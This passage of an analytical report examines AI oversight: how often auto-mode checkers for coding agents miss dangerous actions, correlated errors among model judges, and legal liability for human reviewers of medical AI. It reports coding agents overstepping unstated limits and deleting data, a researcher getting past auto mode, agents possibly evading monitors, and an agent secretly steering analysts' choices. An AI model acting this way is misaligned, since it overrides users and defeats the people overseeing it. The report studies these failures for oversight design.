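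Part of the reason is that 37% of the actions never reached the checker, because they were edits to files in the project folder. An agent can often edit a file to do what it would otherwise do with a shell command. But even among the 160 actions the checker reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions tested | Share caught |
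|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 94% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions that exceeded unclear limits | 19% |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic, 2026 | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the checker | 93% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | One clearly dangerous command per tester | 89% |

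Ji and colleagues stress that their low figure comes from a different kind of work and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. It also predates several improvements to the checker, which is now told, for instance, whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether a destination for code is public. Even so, the table suggests that the checker is good at recognising commands that are dangerous in themselves but poor at recognising those that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them.

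Users might do better than the machine on that second kind, since they know what they meant, but none of these tests can show whether they do. Ji and colleagues had no human reviewers for comparison, and Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own at stake. A useful experiment would plant ambiguous actions in users' real work, with a safe way to undo them, and compare the users' decisions with the machine's.

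Auto mode also has to stop attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario are far from independent, so it is safer to count only the 72 scenarios as independent cases. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 4%, compared with 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

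The test also provides little evidence about the checker, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August an outside researcher got past auto mode in a small number of trials with an attack outside the commissioned set. More capable agents may also be able to evade automated monitors deliberately, so a miss rate measured on today's agents may not hold for later ones.

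### Why two miss rates don't multiply

Two checkers usually don't make independent errors, because some cases are hard for everybody. If each misses 10% of dangerous commands, the chance that both miss the same one is therefore usually higher than the 1% you get by multiplying their miss rates.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 dangerous commands are easy to recognise and 200 are hard, and that each checker misses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Each then misses 100 commands, or 10%. On average, both checkers will miss 32 of the hard commands (40% × 40% of 200) and about 0.5 of the easy ones. That total is more than three times the ten predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates (10% × 10%), even though neither checker has copied the other.

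In general, let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that the two checkers miss a particular dangerous command. If they judge it separately, the share that gets past both is

average(m₁ · m₂) = average(m₁) · average(m₂) + covariance(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when both checkers tend to miss the same commands. It can be negative if each is good at what the other is bad at, and such a pair does better than independent checkers would.

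In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the checker missed 11.0%. Multiplying these rates predicts that about 100 commands would pass both checks, and 110 did. The prediction is close only because the testers missed so many. Even if they had missed every command that the checker missed, the total would have been 116.

The same equation applies to an agent and its checker. Ghanem uses it for programs that write software and programs that test that software. To measure the problem, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on similar errors from another source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the checker tends to overlook the errors that the agent tends to make.

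This ratio can't be calculated from Anthropic's figures because they cover different kinds of danger. The checker missed 17% of the overeager actions Anthropic's agent took and about 6% of the generated attempts to leak data. A fair test would plant overeager actions from another company's agent.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem describes two studies from 2026 that repeated this with coding agents. In one, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, a vote among five gave less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A second machine therefore helps, but less than it would if its errors were independent of the first machine's.

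### How often language models err together

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

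Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and warns that this is happening while people rely more on machines to check machines.

Kim and colleagues show that a model judging others marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. As a result, it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company. In auto mode, the checker and the agent are usually both Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker removes one way for errors to spread, but it doesn't remove the errors that both models would make anyway.

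In the most recent measurement, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models, including some of the strongest, which of two answers was better on questions that people had already settled. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that one judge's errors don't help predict another's. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

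If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, the second would disagree with 92% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would disagree with only about 40% of them.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation r into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

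For these three models, the effective number is 1.4. For ten judges made from five smaller models, each prompted in two styles, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number was about 3.5. So agreement among all ten is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges would be.

Buying the checker from another company does not reliably solve the problem. In this test, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as among three models from Google. A much weaker model may make different mistakes, but it can make too many to be useful as a checker. The correlation between the strong models and much weaker ones was only 0.07, yet a vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

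Even using a different kind of model as the checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. The comparison included only two decision models, which is too few to generalise from.

These studies all had models answer questions or grade, and none tested whether the models would approve a command. The correlations may differ in auto mode, so someone has to measure them there before relying on a second model.

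Ghanem recommends using fixed tools where possible, because they don't learn from the same data as the language models. A sandbox, which limits the files and servers that a command can reach, applies the same limits however persuasive or confused the agent is. But it blocks only what somebody thought to restrict, and it can't check whether a permitted action is the one the user wanted.

### What a machine can take over from the person

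A machine can take over much of the detection. Auto mode caught over six times as many commands that are dangerous in themselves as the testers did. A machine can also check consistently, since it applies the same scrutiny to the fiftieth prompt as to the first.

Consistency is a drawback when a checker fails to recognise a new kind of harm, because it will miss that harm everywhere. If a harmful command of that kind reaches 1,000 users and each has a 5% chance of noticing it, about 50 will notice and some may report it. An automated checker that can't recognise the harm could approve the command all 1,000 times without anyone learning of the problem.

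The machine lacks information about what the user wants. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users seldom list what is off-limits. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. A cautious agent deletes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In the scenarios tested, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them without that statement.

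The checker has the same difficulty. Anthropic found that in most of its misses, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. The company tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every attempt made the checker worse overall.

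*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests checkers by keeping the action the same and changing only whether someone has authorised it, so that a checker can't succeed just by recognising dangerous-looking commands. It also warns that if a checker wrongly refuses too many actions, people may switch it off or grant the agent broader permissions. A checker that blocks whenever consent is uncertain could therefore fail to protect anyone.

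Correctly predicting what a user would decide doesn't give a machine the authority to accept a risk. A machine could get better at such predictions, perhaps from a record of earlier decisions, and might even judge what the user wants more reliably than the user does when tired. But suppose an agent is about to delete a data set that has no backup. The machine checking it can work out that the loss would be permanent. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on whether the owner still needs the data, and the owner is entitled to decide that even if the machine would have guessed right. Sometimes the user at the keyboard isn't entitled to decide either, because the data belong to a customer or another department.

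Ghanem similarly concludes that machines can do much of the checking, but a person still has to decide what the system should do and be able to stop it from outside. The person can do both without approving each command.

The person has to reach that decision independently, which is difficult after working closely with the agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 data analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme. The researchers had secretly told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options in each of four choices about method. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence.

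Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They changed 60% of these choices when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. In a questionnaire at the end, 52% of respondents thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But the analysts' agreement is weak evidence that the agent was right, and an organisation shouldn't count it as an independent second opinion.

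## Who is responsible when the check fails

A human check can catch errors, and it can make somebody answerable for the decision. An answerable person can explain the decision to whoever it affects, can change it, and may have to pay or face discipline if it was wrong. A signature is enough to make somebody answerable, but the checker needs evidence, time and skill to catch errors.

A check can make someone responsible for a decision without catching many errors. The Cigna doctors who signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds each can't have caught many wrong ones, yet a doctor was responsible for every refusal. Conversely, Anthropic's automated checker caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, but nobody can sue a language model or dismiss it for negligence.

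### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as "high-risk", including those used in hiring, lending, policing and many medical devices. *Article 14* of the Act requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The maker must also help them stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output.

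When a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the maker has the duty to make people aware of this bias, while the hospital or employer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. A separate article requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, and that makers should have to show that their measures work. Otherwise a maker might just put a warning in the manual.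 Such a warning is unlikely to achieve much, since even a 20-hour course did not protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from bad advice.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. One wrongly accepted output doesn't prove automation bias, because the examiner might have made the same mistake alone. Sometimes nobody can say which answer was right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring program whose maker promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but an overseer may still reasonably judge the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Planted errors would provide better evidence, but an employer that records a low catch rate also creates evidence that a claimant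 can use against it.

These rules for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to support their learning.

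Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company can't avoid the article by adding a person who changes nothing. The person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they need the authority and competence to change the decision.

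The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court asked whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score. If it did, the decision counted as automated even though an employee could have decided otherwise. They conclude that an employer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The court's test is good because it is based on what determined the outcome. But it is hard to apply from outside, since the person affected can't see how much the employee relied on the score.

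### American rules

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises health professionals depends partly on whether they can check its recommendations. In 2016 Congress exempted some of these programs from the legal definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the exemption. One condition is that the professional must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the program. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the program uses and how they developed and tested the program, and that the program point out missing or unexpected patient data.

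Programs that analyse medical images remain devices, so the exemption doesn't cover software that reads mammograms or photographs of moles. It also doesn't cover urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the program's reasons. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records, but it would if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is that automation bias increases under time pressure, which fits the evidence from drivers.

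This approach is weak because it depends on whether a doctor could review the recommendation, not on whether doctors do. A program can avoid FDA review because a doctor can check its recommendations, and then be used in a clinic where the doctor has a minute to spare for each patient. The AI Act has a similar gap. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a maker can sometimes classify its own system as not high-risk because the system isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The maker doesn't have to consider automation bias when making that classification.

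Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified clinician makes the decision. That clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' records would break this rule, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would need the insurer's own records to prove it. Insurers can still let a program approve care without a clinician.

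### What jurors made of a missed bleed

In American malpractice cases, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the duty of care. A team from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall tested how AI affects that judgement in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the invented case that 282 participants read. A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a CT scan of the brain. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, and the missed bleed causes irreversible brain damage.

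In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result; in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two reads. The 22-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read, but the figure calculated from these counts is 41%.

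Both radiologists missed the same bleed, dismissed the same correct flag and did the same harm. The additional read caught nothing, but it made the radiologist look more careful. This gives a hospital a reason to have radiologists record an unaided judgement first even if doing so doesn't improve their catch rate. Let s be the chance that a reading leads to such a lawsuit, Δv the fall in the chance of losing it, and D the compensation. Adding this saving to the earlier rule for the better reading order, the hospital gains if

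p · Δc · L + s · Δv · D > Δk

Suppose one reading in 50,000 leads to a lawsuit over $1 million, and Δv is 0.22, as in the experiment. The legal saving alone is then $4.40 a reading, enough to pay for almost two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. But if the first term is zero, the hospital saves money only because patients with the same injury win less often.

The experiment can't show whether the radiologist benefited from reading twice or from reading before seeing the AI's result. A third version, in which the radiologist read twice after seeing the AI's result, would have separated these explanations. The participants also answered individually after reading a short written case, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates, and the patient has to prove that the mistake caused the injury. But most malpractice cases settle, and lawyers decide what to offer partly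 by guessing what a jury would do, so even a rough measure of jurors' reactions can affect real cases.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, which used a similar story, half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that this share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. He suspects that people who don't know the error rate think AI is more accurate than it is.

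The relevant error rate depends on what the machine decided. In the invented clinic described earlier, 270 of the 365 flags (74%) were false alarms. A juror who hears only that the program detects 95% of cases may think a doctor was reckless to dismiss a flag, but one who also knows that most flags were false alarms will understand why a careful doctor often does so.

### The doctor as a crumple zone

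*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless and possibly harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the flag was right and the doctor overrode it, the patient suffers from the delay and may sue.

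A small calculation shows how this affects decisions. Let q be the chance that the lump is cancer, once the doctor has considered both the ultrasound and the flag. Let B be the harm of a needless biopsy and L the harm of a missed cancer. A biopsy is in the patient's interest when

q > B / (L + B)

If a missed cancer (L) is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy (B), a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 2%. A doctor who also fears a lawsuit counts the personal harm from a wrong override, A, which lowers this threshold to B / (L + A + B). If the doctor gives the lawsuit as much weight as the patient's harm, the threshold falls to about 1%. Patients whose chance of cancer is between 1% and 2% then have biopsies that, on balance, are bad for them. A repeat ultrasound in a few months may be better, because it limits the harm of a wrong override without a biopsy.

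Fear of liability also discourages doctors from challenging all-clears. Penn State reports that mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear can cite the AI's result in their defense, but if they dismiss a correct flag, the plaintiff can cite it against them. Agreeing is therefore safer for the radiologist in both situations, which undermines a check that depends on their willingness to disagree.

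Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on doctors to check AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, likewise calls the doctor's check a "crutch" that lets manufacturers pass risk on to users. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises an article by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, which describes much human oversight of medical AI as symbolic because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to quick approvals.

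In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the system and its makers.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving. The investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' inattention. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which settled with the family,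 but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that required somebody to watch for hours while almost nothing happened, which people are known to do badly.

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies can do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that its human check works before relying on that check. At present, critics instead have to show that a check fails, usually without access to the records.

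### Reasons to keep a doctor answerable

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea of care without doctors. In its August 2026 framework, the AMA says that doctors' tasks will change but their lasting responsibilities will not, including human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anybody with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

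The *JAMA* essay published the same week argues that by 2030 AI will probably be ready to do some, and perhaps many, of medicine's cognitive tasks on its own. The disagreement is partly about different things, since the essay is about accuracy in tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, while Whyte doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. If he is right, doctors are necessary for reasons unrelated to how many errors they catch, but that doesn't mean they should sign every output.

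Patients' willingness to accept AI depends on how they are asked. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2022, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. But 86% of the patients asked at the two English hospitals agreed to let DERM decide about their skin lesion. They were asked only about one program, and people's views of AI may also have changed in the meantime. Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor who also works for an AI healthcare company, argues in the Los Angeles Times that for many Americans the alternative to AI is nothing, rather than a trusted doctor. His employer stands to gain from that argument, though the shortage of doctors is real.

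The right to contest a decision is a stronger reason to keep a human reviewer. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Appeals also make better use of an examiner's time than routine approval, because the people affected pick out the doubtful cases and often bring information the machine lacked, such as a diagnosis missing from an insurer's records.

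Appeals only work if people know that something has gone wrong. A patient whose insurer refuses an operation knows it the same day, so insurers could rely heavily on appeals to correct wrong refusals, provided that appealing is easy. A screening service has to look for its own missed cancers, because a patient with a missed melanoma believes the all-clear and has no reason to appeal.

### Where else responsibility could lie

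Owens reports that who is liable for AI's errors remains largely unsettled. One answer is to make the developer pay. The EU's new product liability rules will treat software as a product from December 2026, so an injured patient will have to prove that a newly marketed program was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. This gives developers a reason to reduce errors that only they can fix. But a missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because even a good program misses some. Developer liability also wouldn't help the radiologist in the juror experiment, where the program was right. In most American states, the makers of drugs and devices can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, so keeping a doctor in the process may protect the maker.

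Insurance can compensate patients without settling who was at fault. New Zealand does something similar for treatment injuries through a public scheme. An insurer that covers many hospitals can also compare their results and charge more for a program that does badly. However, insurers and indemnity bodies may still require a clinician's signature, as others do. According to the Medical Brief, a framework from Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, favours systems in which a clinician validates and signs off AI outputs.

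W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would give institutions more of the work of governing medical AI. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he divides that work among hospitals, central bodies such as the FDA, and the clinician in the room, who ends up with a large share. He describes a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A single doctor would have trouble noticing such a failure. If a program's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, a doctor who sees 40 of its results should expect four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital that audits 2,000 results should expect 200 errors instead of 100, a difference too large to be chance.

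The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that, in the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear, limited role in oversight, with training and continuing support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test programs as if no expert would check them, and experts to audit random samples once the programs are in use. He accepts that small or poor hospitals may lack the staff for local monitoring. Duke Health's *Comment* says that for the check to protect patients, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A hospital could use this list to decide who is to blame for a missed error, and should take responsibility itself if the clinician lacked any of the four.

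A hospital can also name one person who sets the program's limits but doesn't approve individual cases. That person would choose the threshold, decide which cases must always go to a doctor, and stop the program if its error rate rises. English health services already have to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the risk assessment of new health software. The person who sets the limits can reasonably be held responsible for the threshold, because they have the data and the time to choose it well.

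These arrangements ask different things of a doctor who disagrees with a flag.

| Arrangement | Who answers for a harmful error | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs off every case | The doctor, and usually the employer | Decide alone, write down the reasons and bear the risk of being wrong |
| Developer liability | The developer, if the program was defective | Keep the program's output and version number as evidence; still answer for overriding a correct flag |
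| Insurance without proof of fault | The insurer or public scheme | Report the disagreement and the outcome honestly |
| Institutional monitoring | The hospital | Record the disagreement so that the hospital can look for a pattern |
| A named person who sets limits | That person, for the limits | Follow the agreed procedure, such as a second opinion, and report limits that seem wrong |

A hospital can combine the last three. In the thyroid case, the doctor would record the disagreement and ask a colleague to look at the ultrasound without seeing the flag. If both thought it was a cyst, the hospital would support the decision not to take a biopsy. The named person would later check how many such cysts turned out to be cancer and adjust the program's threshold if necessary. The doctor would still have to examine the patient carefully and explain the decision, but would no longer be the only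 person answerable for a program that somebody else chose and set up.

Without the power to switch the program off, or the money to audit it, the named person would become a crumple zone too.
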